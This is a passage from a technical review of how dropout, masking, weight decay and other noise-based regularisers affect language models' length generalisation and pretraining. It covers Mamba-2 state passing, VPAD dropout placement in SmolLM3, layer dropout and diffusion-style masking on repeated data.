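They don't explain why weight decay speeds up the decline. Its effect does seem to need a long run. When they trained a larger model for only another billion tokens, weight decay made no difference, and a rough calculation shows why that is weak evidence. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay setting. Over the short run, this adds up to a shrinkage of about 0.2%. Over the full run of the 400-million-parameter models, it would remove almost all of any weight that the training data did nothing to maintain. (Weight decay has benefits elsewhere, for example when a model passes over the same data many times.)

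### States that a recurrent model has never visited

A state space model updates its state at each token by

h_t = A_t·h_{t−1} + B_t·x_t,

and predicts the next token from h_t. Training normally starts every text from a state of all zeros. A model trained on 2K texts therefore learns to predict only from states that it can reach within 2K steps of zero. On a longer text the state may wander elsewhere. In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that the spread of the state's values was almost twice as large at position 8K as at position 2K, mostly because of a few parts of the state.

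Their *unexplored states hypothesis* is that recurrent models fail on long texts because they overfit to the states reached in training and then reach different ones. This explains why training for a long time on short texts is harmful and why training on longer texts helps.

To see how a failing model uses its context, they defined a measure called Effective Remembrance. It compares the model's prediction after a whole text with its prediction after the same text minus the first t tokens:

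EffRem_T(t) = TV(prediction from tokens 0 to T, prediction from tokens t to T).

TV is the total variation distance that Bau and Andreas used to score their predictors. If deleting the first 100 tokens of an 8K text moves 5% of the probability to different next tokens, Effective Remembrance at t = 100 is 0.05. One would expect it to be close to zero for ordinary text, since the opening words of a long document rarely affect the next word thousands of tokens later. It was high in the models that failed on long texts, meaning that their predictions depended heavily on the first tokens. This suggests that reading those tokens had impaired their handling of recent text.

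If unfamiliar states are the cause, training from more varied starting states should fix the problem without training on long texts. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tried four ways to set the starting state, each closer than the last to the states a model reaches in use. For each one, they trained the official Mamba-2 models for 100 more steps, about 0.02% of the original training.

| Starting state | 370M parameters | 780M | 1.3B |
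|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise of fixed strength | Slight improvement | Fails | Fails |
| Gaussian noise fitted to final states | Large improvement | Large improvement | Fails |
| Final state of an unrelated text | Works to 32K | Works to 32K | Works to 32K |
| Final state of the preceding chunk of the same text | Works to 32K | Works to 32K | Works to 32K |

For the fitted noise, the authors kept a running average of the mean and variance of the final states in each part of the network, and drew each value independently from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. The values in real states depend on one another, and the authors suspect that these dependencies grow stronger in larger models, which would explain why the fitted noise failed at 1.3 billion parameters. Their State Passing method keeps all the dependencies by starting from another text's final state. They still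 started from the zero state a tenth of the time, so that the model could also begin a text with no earlier context.

State Passing worked as well as continuing the same text, so the model didn't need training on long texts, only exposure to the kind of state they produce. With 500 training steps, it extended good predictions from 2K to 128K tokens. In a separate test on a smaller model, fixed noise worked at moderate strengths, but too much harmed performance and too little had no effect.

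As in the captioning experiment, noise helped most when it resembled what the model would meet in use.

A model could predict long text well while forgetting everything except the last 2K tokens, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also tested retrieval. They hid a short number, or passkey, in a long stretch of filler and asked for it at the end. After training with fitted noise on texts of 2K tokens, the 780-million-parameter model found the passkey every time in texts of 256K. They avoided State Passing in this test because the final state of a passkey text has just held that text's answer. State Passing improved scores at lengths up to 256K on BABILong, which tests reasoning about facts scattered through a long text. In a third test, small models learned to copy random sequences of 50 to 100 tokens. On sequences of 300, State Passing raised the share of correctly copied characters from 27% to 47%.

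### Why the position of the dropout mask matters

Transformers have no single running state to replace, so Vasylenko and colleagues used dropout. They argue that modern transformers usually apply dropout in the wrong place.

In such a network, each position has a vector called the residual stream. Each sublayer, either attention or a feed-forward network, computes an output from this vector and adds it to the vector. The sublayer first normalises its input, usually by dividing every value by the root mean square of all the values. A linear layer then computes weighted sums of the normalised values.

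Standard implementations apply dropout to a sublayer's output just before adding it to the stream. Normalisation comes next and interferes with dropout's rescaling. The vector from the introduction, (3, −6, 1.5, 9), has a root mean square of 5.66, and normalisation turns it into (0.53, −1.06, 0.26, 1.59). Dropout at 0.25 gave (4, −8, 0, 12), which has a root mean square of 7.48 and normalises to (0.53, −1.07, 0, 1.60). Dropout had enlarged the surviving values to make up for the missing one, but normalisation almost exactly undoes this.

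The general formula allows for the part of the stream that the mask doesn't touch. Write each value as x = r + u, where u is the latest sublayer's output and r is everything already in the stream. With dropout, the value becomes

r + b·u/(1 − p),

where b is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Its average is still x. Its average square, however, grows by p/(1 − p) times the average of u². If κ is the average of u² divided by the average of x², the average square grows by a factor of 1 + κp/(1 − p). The normalisation divides by the square root of the average square, so it shrinks the average value by

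(1 + κp/(1 − p))^(−1/2).

At p = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, this factor is 1/√1.214, or 0.91, so the next linear layer trains on inputs whose average is 9% smaller than it would be without dropout. Turning dropout off raises that average by 10%, to a level the layer wasn't trained on.

This calculation includes only the latest mask, but r contains the outputs of earlier sublayers, which dropout has also disturbed. If the entire stream consisted of uncorrelated masked outputs, the factor would be about √0.7, or 0.84.

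Vasylenko and colleagues call the standard position *Pre-Norm* dropout. Their alternative, *Pre-Linear* dropout, normalises first and applies the mask just before the linear layer. No normalisation follows to cancel the rescaling, so the average matches its value without dropout, but the variance is still too large by p/(1 − p) times the average square of the normalised values.

Their third version, Variance-Preserving Affine Dropout (VPAD), also corrects the variance. It multiplies the masked value by one number and adds another:

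z = α·b·x + β.

Here x is the normalised value. If the normalised values have mean μ and variance σ², the required numbers are

α = σ / √((1 − p)(σ² + pμ²)) and β = μ(1 − α(1 − p)).

If μ = 0.6, σ² = 0.64 and p = 0.3, then α is about 1.11 and β is about 0.14. A surviving value is multiplied by 1.11 and then increased by 0.14, while a dropped value becomes 0.14 instead of 0. VPAD recalculates α and β for every token.

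| Version, with p = 0.3 | Mean of the linear layer's inputs | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout, as in use | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Pre-Norm, with κ = 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Pre-Linear | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| VPAD | 0.60 | 0.64 |

VPAD leaves some mismatch because it weakens correlations between the linear layer's inputs, which also affect the layer's output. In a real network with 36 layers, Vasylenko and colleagues measured an average error in the output variance of 9% in the first half of the layers and 6% in the second half with VPAD, compared with 29% and 37% with Pre-Linear dropout.

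VPAD also distorts individual values in a way that the means and variances don't show. In the example, a clean value of 2.0 becomes 2.35 seven times in ten and 0.14 otherwise, for an average of 1.68. On average, every value moves 23% closer to the token's mean of 0.6. At p = 0.3, the formula for α makes this shrinkage at least 16% for any token, so VPAD weakens the differences between a token's values at least about as much as Pre-Norm dropout does. If a weakened signal in training were enough to spoil performance on long texts, VPAD should suffer too. Unlike VPAD, Pre-Norm dropout also shifts the mean, and perhaps only that shift does damage. An engineer could test this by keeping dropout in its standard position and multiplying the normalised values by a constant that restores their mean.

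### Results from 4K to 256K

Vasylenko and colleagues compared the three versions in the 400-million-parameter transformers they trained from scratch, all with p = 0.1. One test was the simplest needle-in-a-haystack task, in which a model must find one fact in a long irrelevant text. At 8K, four times the training length, VPAD scored about 50 out of 100 and Pre-Linear dropout just under 30. Pre-Norm dropout, the standard version, did worse on this test than training without dropout or weight decay, so trying it alone would have suggested that dropout harms length generalisation.

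They then took SmolLM3, an open language model with 3 billion parameters, at a stage when its developers had trained it only on texts of up to 4K tokens. They continued pretraining it on about a billion more tokens, again in texts of 4K.

They also changed SmolLM3's attention. Most of its layers use a position signal called RoPE, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on their positions. Distances beyond 4K tokens would produce combinations of angles that the model had never processed, so they restricted these layers to a sliding window of the latest 4K. The remaining layers have no position signal and can still attend to the whole text. After this change, no layer receives an unfamiliar position signal, but the first row of the table shows that this wasn't enough by itself.

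| Continual pretraining with sliding windows | Needle, 8K | Needle, 16K | Needle, 128K | Needle, 256K | RULER, 4K | RULER, 8K | RULER, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Pre-Norm, p = 0.3 | 82.2 | 6.2 | 0 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Pre-Linear, p = 0.1 | 100 | 75.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 79.7 | 47.8 | 3.4 |
| Pre-Linear, p = 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 94.4 | 36.6 | 78.9 | 50.9 | 21.7 |
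| Pre-Linear, p = 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| VPAD, p = 0.1 | 100 | 57.2 | 0 | 0 | 80.4 | 45.2 | 2.0 |
| VPAD, p = 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 86.0 | 49.4 | 79.9 | 55.0 | 19.4 |
| VPAD, p = 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

On the needle test, the model without dropout failed every time at twice its training length, while the model with Pre-Linear dropout at 0.3 succeeded every time at 64 times its training length. The benefit also depends systematically on the dropout rate, especially at the longest lengths. A rate of 0.1 gives most of the benefit at 8K but almost none at 128K.

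Models do less well on RULER because many of its tasks are harder than finding one fact. Even the best models lost more than 20 points between 4K and 8K tokens, and by 32K they scored under 30.

At the same rate, Pre-Linear dropout may add more noise than Pre-Norm dropout, because it disturbs everything the sublayer reads while Pre-Norm dropout disturbs only the latest addition to the stream. This could make the comparison between placements unfair. But Pre-Linear dropout at 0.1 also beat Pre-Norm dropout at 0.3 on every long test in the table except those where both scored close to zero, so the amount of noise probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

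Dropout at a rate of 0.3 lowered scores at the original length. The RULER score at 4K fell from 83.5 to 77.8 with VPAD and to 74.1 with Pre-Linear dropout. The average on eight standard short-text tests fell from 68.8 to 67.2 and 65.7, respectively. At a rate of 0.1, the short-text average was slightly higher than the original with either method. Pre-Norm dropout at 0.3 scored 76.1 on RULER at 4K, two points above Pre-Linear dropout, even though Pre-Norm's training inputs had the wrong mean. This mismatch should be present at every length, so its harm must somehow grow as texts get longer. Vasylenko and colleagues suggest that the mismatch activates the wrong neurons and that attention spreads the errors to later tokens, but they don't test this directly.

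### Comparison with training on long texts

Vasylenko and colleagues started from an intermediate stage of SmolLM3. After that stage, SmolLM3's developers trained it on roughly 100 billion more tokens and extended its context to 64K, so the finished model allows a comparison between dropout and this more usual remedy. For this test, Vasylenko and colleagues trained their own models on 1.5 billion tokens in 8K-token texts, keeping the 4K windows and using dropout at 0.3. One version also used attention scaling, which sharpens the attention weights as a text grows longer.

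The task was to learn from worked examples in the prompt. A longer prompt contains more examples, so a model that uses them should do better on longer prompts.

| Length | Finished SmolLM3 | With adjusted position signals | VPAD | VPAD with attention scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 54.5 | 48.1 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 32K | 73.2 | 70.2 | 65.9 | 71.4 |
| 64K | 78.2 | 76.9 | 66.1 | 72.8 |
| 128K | 4.6 | 83.3 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
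| 256K | 0 | 77.2 | 68.4 | 76.6 |
| 512K | 0 | 57.4 | 68.0 | 76.2 |

Training on long texts still gives better results over much of the range. From 32K to 256K, the finished model beats both VPAD models if users adjust its position signals with a method called YaRN for texts longer than 64K. The VPAD models do better at 8K and 512K, and they needed about 1/65 of the additional training. Dropout therefore looks like a way to get moderate performance at extreme lengths with little additional training, but a poor substitute for long texts when a developer has the resources to train on them.

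Attention scaling raised VPAD's score by about 8 points from 128K to 512K. The two methods apparently solve different problems.

### Dropout in Mamba2

Vasylenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba2 model that had been trained only on texts of up to 2K tokens. It passed the needle test at 8K but failed completely at 16K. After training on half a billion more tokens with Pre-Linear dropout or VPAD at 0.2, it succeeded every time at 16K. At 32K, it scored 22.8 with Pre-Linear dropout and 45.0 with VPAD. Further training without dropout left the 16K and 32K scores at zero, and Pre-Norm dropout raised the 16K score only to 11.8.

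Unlike SmolLM3, Mamba2 did not lose performance at its training length. Its RULER score at 2K rose from 38.3 to 48.9 with Pre-Linear dropout and to 50.9 with VPAD, while further training without dropout brought it to about 42. The best dropout rate also differed between the two models, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 roughly halved Mamba2's needle scores at 32K.

The small Mamba2 models trained from scratch varied a lot between runs. On the copying task at 150 tokens, average accuracy over five runs was 33% with weight decay, 43% without it and 69% with VPAD, but the standard deviations ranged from 14 to 22 points. These runs are clearer evidence that VPAD helps than that weight decay hurts.

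### Why dropout might help at all

The mismatch between training and use explains why one kind of dropout might work better than another, but not why dropout works better than no dropout, since a network trained without dropout has no such mismatch.

Vasylenko and colleagues argue that dropout reduces overfitting to the training length, as it reduces other overfitting. Their results with weight averaging, which also has a regularising effect, give this some support. When they averaged the weights of ten checkpoints from SmolLM3's training, with sliding windows but no further training, the needle score at 8K rose from 0 to 41.2. Randomly dropping attention weights helped somewhat on RULER but not on the needle test.

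A more specific explanation is attention dispersion. If a model spreads its attention evenly over s tokens, each contributes only 1/s of the output, so a token's influence fades as the text grows. In *Learning What's Missing*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025) study this effect in a task where a transformer must list the tokens that have not yet appeared. They prove a lower bound for a one-layer model with even attention. If the scores of absent and present tokens differ by at least C after one or two tokens, and the scores meet a balance condition, the difference is at least 2C/s after s tokens. With C = 5, an absent token starts out about 150 times as likely as a present one. After 20 tokens, the guaranteed difference is only 0.5, which makes it about 1.6 times as likely.

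Zsámboki and colleagues suggest that dropout counteracts this by making the model learn larger differences. They argue that each random subnetwork learns to separate the tokens well enough alone, and that the subnetworks' contributions add up when dropout is off. The usual rescaling weakens this argument because it keeps the network's average total the same in training and in use. The model might still learn larger differences to stay correct under most random masks.

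Researchers trained 260,000 tiny models with randomly chosen settings. Among models whose embeddings had spare capacity and which were tested on inputs much longer than those in training, the best ones tended to have more dropout on the embeddings. This correlation suggests that dropout may help, but it brought no significant improvement in larger models that predict legal moves in Othello. The researchers don't know whether those models were too narrow or whether something else was responsible.

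*Layer Normalization Improves Length Generalization*, by Li, Boduljak and Zhou, reports a related change in much larger models, where the variance of attention outputs falls as sequences get longer. Later layers then receive inputs with a different spread from those in training. Dropout constantly varies the spread of a layer's inputs, so it may teach the layer to tolerate such changes. This explanation would be close to the unexplored states hypothesis, with dropout as a crude way to explore. Nobody has yet measured whether the disturbances from dropout resemble those from extra length.

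### The conflicting result on addition

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained a transformer with 25 million parameters to add numbers of up to 40 digits and tested it on numbers of up to 100 digits. They wrote the digits in reverse order, so that the model could carry as people do on paper, and labelled each digit to show which ones belonged together. The best runs got more than 98% of the 100-digit sums exactly right. A dropout rate of 0.2 severely impaired performance on long numbers, but a rate of 0.1 made no significant difference.

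Vasylenko and colleagues blame the train–test mismatch caused by badly placed dropout. This is plausible, but they didn't run the obvious test of repeating the addition experiment with Pre-Linear dropout. Their own results also don't show that the standard placement causes severe harm. SmolLM3's RULER score at 8K was slightly higher when it was trained with Pre-Norm dropout at 0.2 (3.7) than without dropout (1.1). Zhou and colleagues' network also normalises values before and after each sublayer, so the formula for the shrinking mean may not apply to it in the same form.

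Another possible explanation is the scoring, which counts a sum as correct only if every digit is right. If dropout lowered the accuracy on each digit from 100% to 99%, and errors were independent, the model would get only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of 100-digit sums right. In most of the runs, over 90% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit. A small loss of precision that would hardly matter in a needle test could therefore look like a collapse in addition. Reporting accuracy per digit at each dropout rate would help distinguish the two explanations.

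The two papers' results also differ on weight decay. Zhou and colleagues found that fairly strong settings of 0.1 and 0.3 slightly improved the chances of good performance on long numbers, whereas Vasylenko and colleagues found that 0.1 harmed language models. The difference may come from the tasks, since placement can't be the cause here. Addition follows one exact rule at every length, and weight decay may help a network settle on that rule, but no such rule fits natural text. Longer training had different effects too. In Zhou and colleagues' best set-up, performance on long numbers generally rose as training went on, so length-based overfitting is not inevitable.

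These results depended heavily on chance. Ten of Zhou and colleagues' models differed only in their starting weights. All ten added numbers of the training lengths perfectly, but their accuracy varied widely at 100 digits. The order of the training examples also affected accuracy. With five runs per setting, a slight benefit from weight decay could easily disappear if the experiment were repeated, though severe harm from dropout probably wouldn't.

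### The last token and the distant needle

In the small experiments, state dropout made networks behave more like the local predictor, which uses only the last token. Dropout helped SmolLM3 find a fact in texts of up to 256K tokens, and Mamba2 in texts of up to 32K tokens. These results may be compatible, although they seem to conflict.

Bau and Andreas measured how much a working network relies on each of two cues that disagree, whereas the needle test measures whether the network still works. The models without dropout failed because they couldn't handle the length, not because they preferred recent text. Dropout could prevent that failure and still make a network rely somewhat more on recent tokens.

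State Passing lowered Effective Remembrance for distant tokens, meaning that the model's ordinary predictions depended less on the beginning of the text, but it also improved the model's answers to questions about facts scattered over long texts. A model can ignore distant text when it is irrelevant and still retrieve it when a question requires it. However, this evidence comes from varying the model's starting state, not from dropout.

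Where the noise is applied may also matter. The theory predicts a bias towards recent tokens when dropout corrupts a recurrent network's hidden state at every step. Vasylenko and colleagues' version for Mamba2 corrupts the input to each layer but leaves the layer's running state intact between tokens, so old and recent tokens are each corrupted once per layer. Dropout also affects old and recent tokens equally in attention, because attention reads distant tokens directly.

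A needle is also an extreme case of the rare but decisive features that the dropout penalty spares, because it appears only once and fully determines the answer.

Researchers have tested only one of these explanations, the effect of placement on long texts, by comparing the three versions of dropout in the same models. That comparison supports masking after normalisation but doesn't isolate the shift in the mean as the cause. No one has tested whether placement also reconciles the results on addition, or whether the models that find distant needles still favour the last token. Researchers could use the SmolLM3 models to study the second question. They could give each version short texts with a surprising last word, fit the local and global predictors to its output, and measure Effective Remembrance in the same models on long documents.

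## Large training comparisons: what the regularisers cost and gain

Dropout helped SmolLM3 and Mamba2 with long texts, but most developers of large language models no longer use it in pretraining. Its main purpose was to prevent overfitting, and a large model has little opportunity to overfit because it is usually trained on each text about once.

### Why one pass leaves little to prevent

When a model trains for a single pass over its data, each batch is new to it when the loss is computed. The training loss is therefore already close to a held-out loss, so there is almost no gap between the two for dropout to narrow.

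Dropout can still weaken correct outputs. In the two-cue example, it reduced the output from 1 to 10/11 even when both cues pointed to the right answer. A network that goes over a small dataset many times may gain more from ignoring chance patterns than it loses in this way, but a network trained on a steady supply of new text has much less to gain.

Developers gave up dropout gradually. Liu and colleagues note that BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a dropout rate of 0.1. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) add in *Don't Drop Dropout* that GPT-3 and OPT kept the original transformer's dropout settings, while PaLM's developers used dropout only in fine-tuning.

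In autumn 2026, Elhoushi et al. and Vasylenko et al. both described dropout as having largely disappeared from pretraining. Part of the evidence is that reports on open LLaMA-style models no longer document dropout, which doesn't prove that their developers set it to zero. Developers of closed models mostly don't disclose such settings, so outsiders don't know whether they use it.

### Dropout in a single pass

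Liu and colleagues tested the new practice by pretraining the same architectures with and without dropout.

| Model | Training text | Dropout settings | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10 billion tokens of web text | 0 and 0.1 | Loss on hidden words, SQuAD, MNLI |
| Pythia, 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters | The Pile, with duplicates removed | 0, 0.3 and early dropout | Next-token loss, BLiMP |

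Early dropout was used only during the first 35% of training. Its inventors reported in 2023 that it helps a network fit its training data better. BLiMP consists of sentence pairs covering 67 grammatical phenomena, with one grammatical sentence in each pair. A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. SQuAD tests question answering, and MNLI tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another. For SQuAD and MNLI, the researchers fine-tuned every BERT model with dropout on for two or three passes through the data, however it had been pretrained.

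The models pretrained without dropout did better on every measure, though only marginally on MNLI. Early dropout was also worse than none. In a comparison on the larger Pythia model, averaged over three seeds, a dropout rate of 0.15 raised the loss less than 0.3 did, but the model still learned more slowly and less stably than without dropout.

Liu and colleagues plot these scores without stating the values, so the drop in performance is hard to quantify. They also describe their models inconsistently, calling the BERT model BERT-base in the main text and BERT-large in an appendix, and giving Pythia's training length as both 1.5 million steps and roughly 220,000. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size because it was the same in two quite different architectures.

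Even without dropout, the BERT models trained on noisy inputs. BERT learns by predicting a randomly chosen 15% of the words, most of which are replaced in the input with blanks or random words. For BERT, the experiment therefore shows that adding dropout to this noise is harmful.

A model can have a higher loss without being worse at tasks. When Vasylenko and colleagues trained transformers from scratch, their variance-preserving dropout slightly raised the loss within the training length, but the model trained with it had the best retrieval scores at that length.

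Liu and colleagues also tested whether dropout affects how easy it is to change a fact stored in a model. They took facts of the same type, such as which city is the capital of which country, and shuffled the answers. They then trained two editing methods to make BERT give the new answers, and tested BERT on phrasings not used in the editing. One method, MEND, turns a fine-tuning gradient into a targeted change to the weights. It worked slightly better on models pretrained without dropout, and the difference was statistically significant over five seeds. The other method, ReFT, adjusts the network's internal activations and worked equally well on models pretrained with and without dropout.

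Their explanation is that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit has to change more copies, but they didn't look for the copies directly. If this explanation is right, the redundancy that protects a network against damage also makes it harder to correct.

### Skipping whole layers

Layer dropout skips an entire transformer layer for a randomly chosen share of the training sequences, passing the residual stream through unchanged. Skipping a layer 40% of the time saves 40% of that layer's computation, whereas ordinary dropout rarely makes training faster.

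Elhoushi and colleagues, from the chip company Cerebras and the university MBZUAI, ran more than 2,400 training experiments to find the best way to do this. In their recipe, the rate rises from zero in the first layer to a maximum in the last, and all the rates shrink steadily to zero by the end of training. Averaging over layers halves the maximum rate, and averaging over time halves it again, so a maximum of 0.8 saves 20% of the computation.

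The timing mattered a great deal. Saving 10% of the computation raised the validation loss of a model with 906 million parameters by 1.3% with a constant rate in every layer, by 3.2% when the rates grew during training, and by only 0.1% when they shrank.

| Parameters | Highest rate | Computation saved | Loss without layer dropout | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 0.6 | 15% | 1.849 | 1.836 |
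| 3.9 billion | 0.8 | 20% | 1.732 | 1.745 |
| 8.2 billion | 0.99 | 25% | not given | 1.663 |

Elhoushi and colleagues claim savings of up to 25%, but that figure comes from their 8.2-billion-parameter model, and their comparison of the large runs includes no version of it trained without layer dropout. Their claims of a 15% saving with slightly lower loss and a 20% saving with 0.8% higher loss are better supported.

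These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, because constant layer dropout also raised the loss. The case for layer dropout is that it saves computation, not that it prevents overfitting.

Layer dropout also made the models less sensitive to skipped layers. When the researchers removed every second layer from the 3.9-billion-parameter model, the loss rose from 1.732 to 6.446 without layer dropout, but only from 1.745 to 2.129 with it. Higher average dropout rates in training gave more protection. Dropout in alternate layers gave the best protection against skipping layers in the middle of the network, but didn't help when the network stopped early and predicted from an intermediate layer. Rates that rose with depth did help with stopping early, but helped less with skipped layers.

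In the misspelling experiments, each kind of noise likewise protected the translation systems mainly against the corruption it imitated. Here the pattern appears in much larger models and at several noise levels, but the damage was to the network, not to the text it read.

### Training repeatedly on the same text

The results are very different for kinds of text that are too scarce for single-pass training. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 passes. The plain model's validation loss began to rise after about 10,000 steps, or 28 passes, but its benchmark scores started to fall only after about 30,000 steps.

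Gao and colleagues wanted to explain why diffusion language models seem to learn more from repeated data. These models learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text, and the share of blanks varies at random from nearly none to nearly all. The researchers trained an ordinary next-token model on input with the same random masking to separate the effect of the blanks from that of the different training task.

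| Training method | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Plain next-token model, weight decay 0.1 | 46.8 |
| Next-token model with diffusion-style masking | 48.0 |
| Diffusion model | 48.1 |
| Weight decay 0.5 | 50.0 |
| Dropout of 0.1 in the feed-forward (MLP) networks | 51.3 |

The masked next-token model did almost as well as the diffusion model, so most of the diffusion model's advantage probably comes from the masking. Ordinary dropout and stronger weight decay both improved the scores more than masking did.

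Gao and colleagues varied the strength of each regulariser. Token masking fully prevented overfitting at rates of 0.3 and 0.5, but not at 0.1. Dropout in the feed-forward networks worked well at 0.1 and 0.3 but was too strong at 0.5. Dropping attention weights at a rate of 0.1 stopped the validation loss from rising but hardly improved the benchmarks. The paper doesn't report repeated runs with different seeds, so the gap of about one point between the plain and masked models could be partly chance.

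The masking rates are also ambiguous. Gao and colleagues label the diffusion-style run "1.0", although it draws a random rate between 0 and 1 for each sequence. If the other labels are also upper limits, the run labelled 0.3 masked 15% of its tokens on average, and an engineer who used 0.3 as a fixed rate would mask twice as many.

*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that lighter masking worked best. The researchers continued pretraining existing models on general text mixed with only 20 million tokens of mathematical text, which the smallest model went over about 90 times. Masking replaced a token's embedding with the average of all token embeddings. The masking rate varied at random below a limit that rose during training.

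| Highest masking rate | Pass with the lowest validation loss | Lowest validation loss | Average accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.704 | 44.3 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.692 | 44.9 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.689 | 44.9 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.680 | 43.8 |
| 0.4 | after 125 | 0.670 | 42.7 |

Raising the masking rate kept delaying overfitting and lowering the validation loss, but rates above 0.1 made the model worse at solving problems. A developer who chose the rate by validation loss would pick 0.4 and get a model less accurate than one trained without masking.

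Wang and colleagues improved on random masking by masking only tokens that the original model predicted easily. This raised the average from 44.8 to 45.3, while masking the less predictable tokens made almost no difference. They argue that the model has already learned the easy tokens and gains little from processing them again.

Timing matters with repeated data too, though in a different way. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports on 60 models with 45 million parameters, trained on web text for between 1 and 16 passes. The noise in this study changed how the tokeniser divided the text. A tokeniser builds long tokens by merging short pieces, and skipping 5% of the merges at random meant that the same word sometimes arrived as one token and sometimes as several. (This also changes the prediction targets, so it goes beyond input noise in the strict sense.)

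Switching the noise off for the last fifth of training was slightly better than keeping it on throughout, by 0.003 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. With 16 passes over the data, switching it off for the last half was much worse, by 0.093 bits per byte. The models then saw identical tokens for eight passes without noise, which is probably long enough to start memorising them. A schedule that fades out the noise may therefore suit a single pass but let a model memorise text that is repeated many times.

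### Masking as an implicit regulariser

In *Tuning the Implicit Regularizer of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Huang and Mirzasoleiman (2026) studied why hiding tokens would prevent overfitting, using a small artificial task called parity. Each input is a row of values, either +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network isn't given the positions of those k values. During training, it reads the row and the label together, with some values hidden, and has to recover the hidden ones.

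Suppose two positions matter, with values +1 and −1, so the label is −1. If the mask hides only the label, the network can work it out from the two values. If the mask also hides one of the values, the label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0. The average loss therefore has one part that rewards learning the rule and another that penalises any nonzero output when the visible values don't determine the answer.

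With a masking rate of t, the chance that the mask hides exactly one of the k relevant values and the label is

(k + 1)·t·(1 − t)^k.

The share of examples that are informative about the rule is highest at a rate of t = 1/(k + 1). For k = 6, the best rate is about 0.14, which makes 40% of the examples informative. At a rate of 0.5, only 5% are informative, and the rest mainly train the network to make cautious predictions.

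Huang and Mirzasoleiman tested this with 20 values, six of them relevant. An ordinarily trained transformer quickly memorised its training examples but stayed at chance on new ones for a long time before it learned the rule. With masking, its accuracy on training and new examples rose almost together. When the masking rate varies between zero and an upper limit, the best limit in theory is near 0.25. The transformer learned fastest with limits of 0.2 and 0.3, and more slowly and less stably with 0.1 and 0.4.

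A calculation that correctly predicts the useful amount of noise is rare in this literature, but this one predicted the speed of learning, not behaviour on unfamiliar input. The penalty may not explain the whole improvement, because the masked network had to recover hidden inputs as well as labels, which gave it more examples of the same rule.

For natural language, the researchers found the best range of masking rates by experiment and also derived a prediction of it from the statistics of the text. A diffusion model with 50 million parameters reached a test loss of 3.62 when trained with masking rates near one half, compared with 3.88 when trained over the full range from 0 to 1. In a short pretraining run of a model with 8 billion parameters, rates between 0.45 and 0.55 raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 34.2% to 43.0%.

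The same narrow range did worse when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to write out solutions to mathematical problems. The model scored 73.8% on GSM8K with the narrow range, 76.8% with the full range and 78.5% with rates between 0.5 and 1. They suggest that a model trained with half the tokens visible learns to depend on hints that are missing when it has to write a solution from scratch. The best amount of noise therefore depended on how the model would be used, even within ordinary benchmarks.

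### Noise on embeddings in fine-tuning

Jain and colleagues introduced NEFTune in 2023. It is similar to adding Gaussian noise to embeddings, and is applied while a pretrained model learns to follow instructions. They reported that it produced better instruction-tuned models, and it became a standard baseline for later methods.

Its benefits were small in Wang and colleagues' mathematical experiments. Each score below is an average over mathematical benchmarks at the best point in training.

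| Method | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added regulariser | 44.5 | 54.1 | 50.6 |
| NEFTune | 44.9 | 54.3 | 50.9 |
| Weight decay | 44.7 | 54.5 | 51.6 |
| Ordinary dropout | 45.0 | 54.1 | 51.4 |
| Random token masking | 44.8 | 54.1 | 51.1 |
| Masking of predictable tokens | 45.5 | 55.0 | 51.8 |

NEFTune added less than half a point in each model, and it didn't stop the smallest model's scores from collapsing as training continued, while dropout and masking predictable tokens both did. This is not a direct replication, because Wang and colleagues trained on repeated mathematical text, and NEFTune was designed for instruction data. They were also comparing it with a method of their own. Still, the result gives little reason to expect embedding noise to prevent overfitting in general.

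### Benchmarks and unfamiliar input

Nearly all of these comparisons use held-out text or standard benchmarks. They show how much a regulariser hurts performance and how much a model can learn from limited data, but provide little evidence about how the model behaves after a surprising word or in a new domain.

The 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI had similar accuracy on ordinary examples but differed widely on sentences with subject and object swapped. The marginal MNLI difference that Liu and colleagues found therefore can't show whether dropout helped or harmed BERT on the swapped sentences. BLiMP comes closer to testing behaviour on unfamiliar inputs because half of its sentences are ungrammatical, but it tests whether a model recognises the better sentence, not how the model continues after the worse one.

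LAMBADA, one of the benchmarks used by Gao and colleagues, is more suggestive. It tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which a reader can guess only from the broader context. Dropout in the feed-forward networks raised the score from 44.1 to 56.6, almost half of the total gain over the six benchmarks. The model may have become better at using global context, whereas Bau and Andreas found that state dropout favours the last token. But the passages are ordinary text in which the last token and the earlier ones agree. The model without dropout had also overfitted badly, and a model that overfitted less would do better on LAMBADA anyway.

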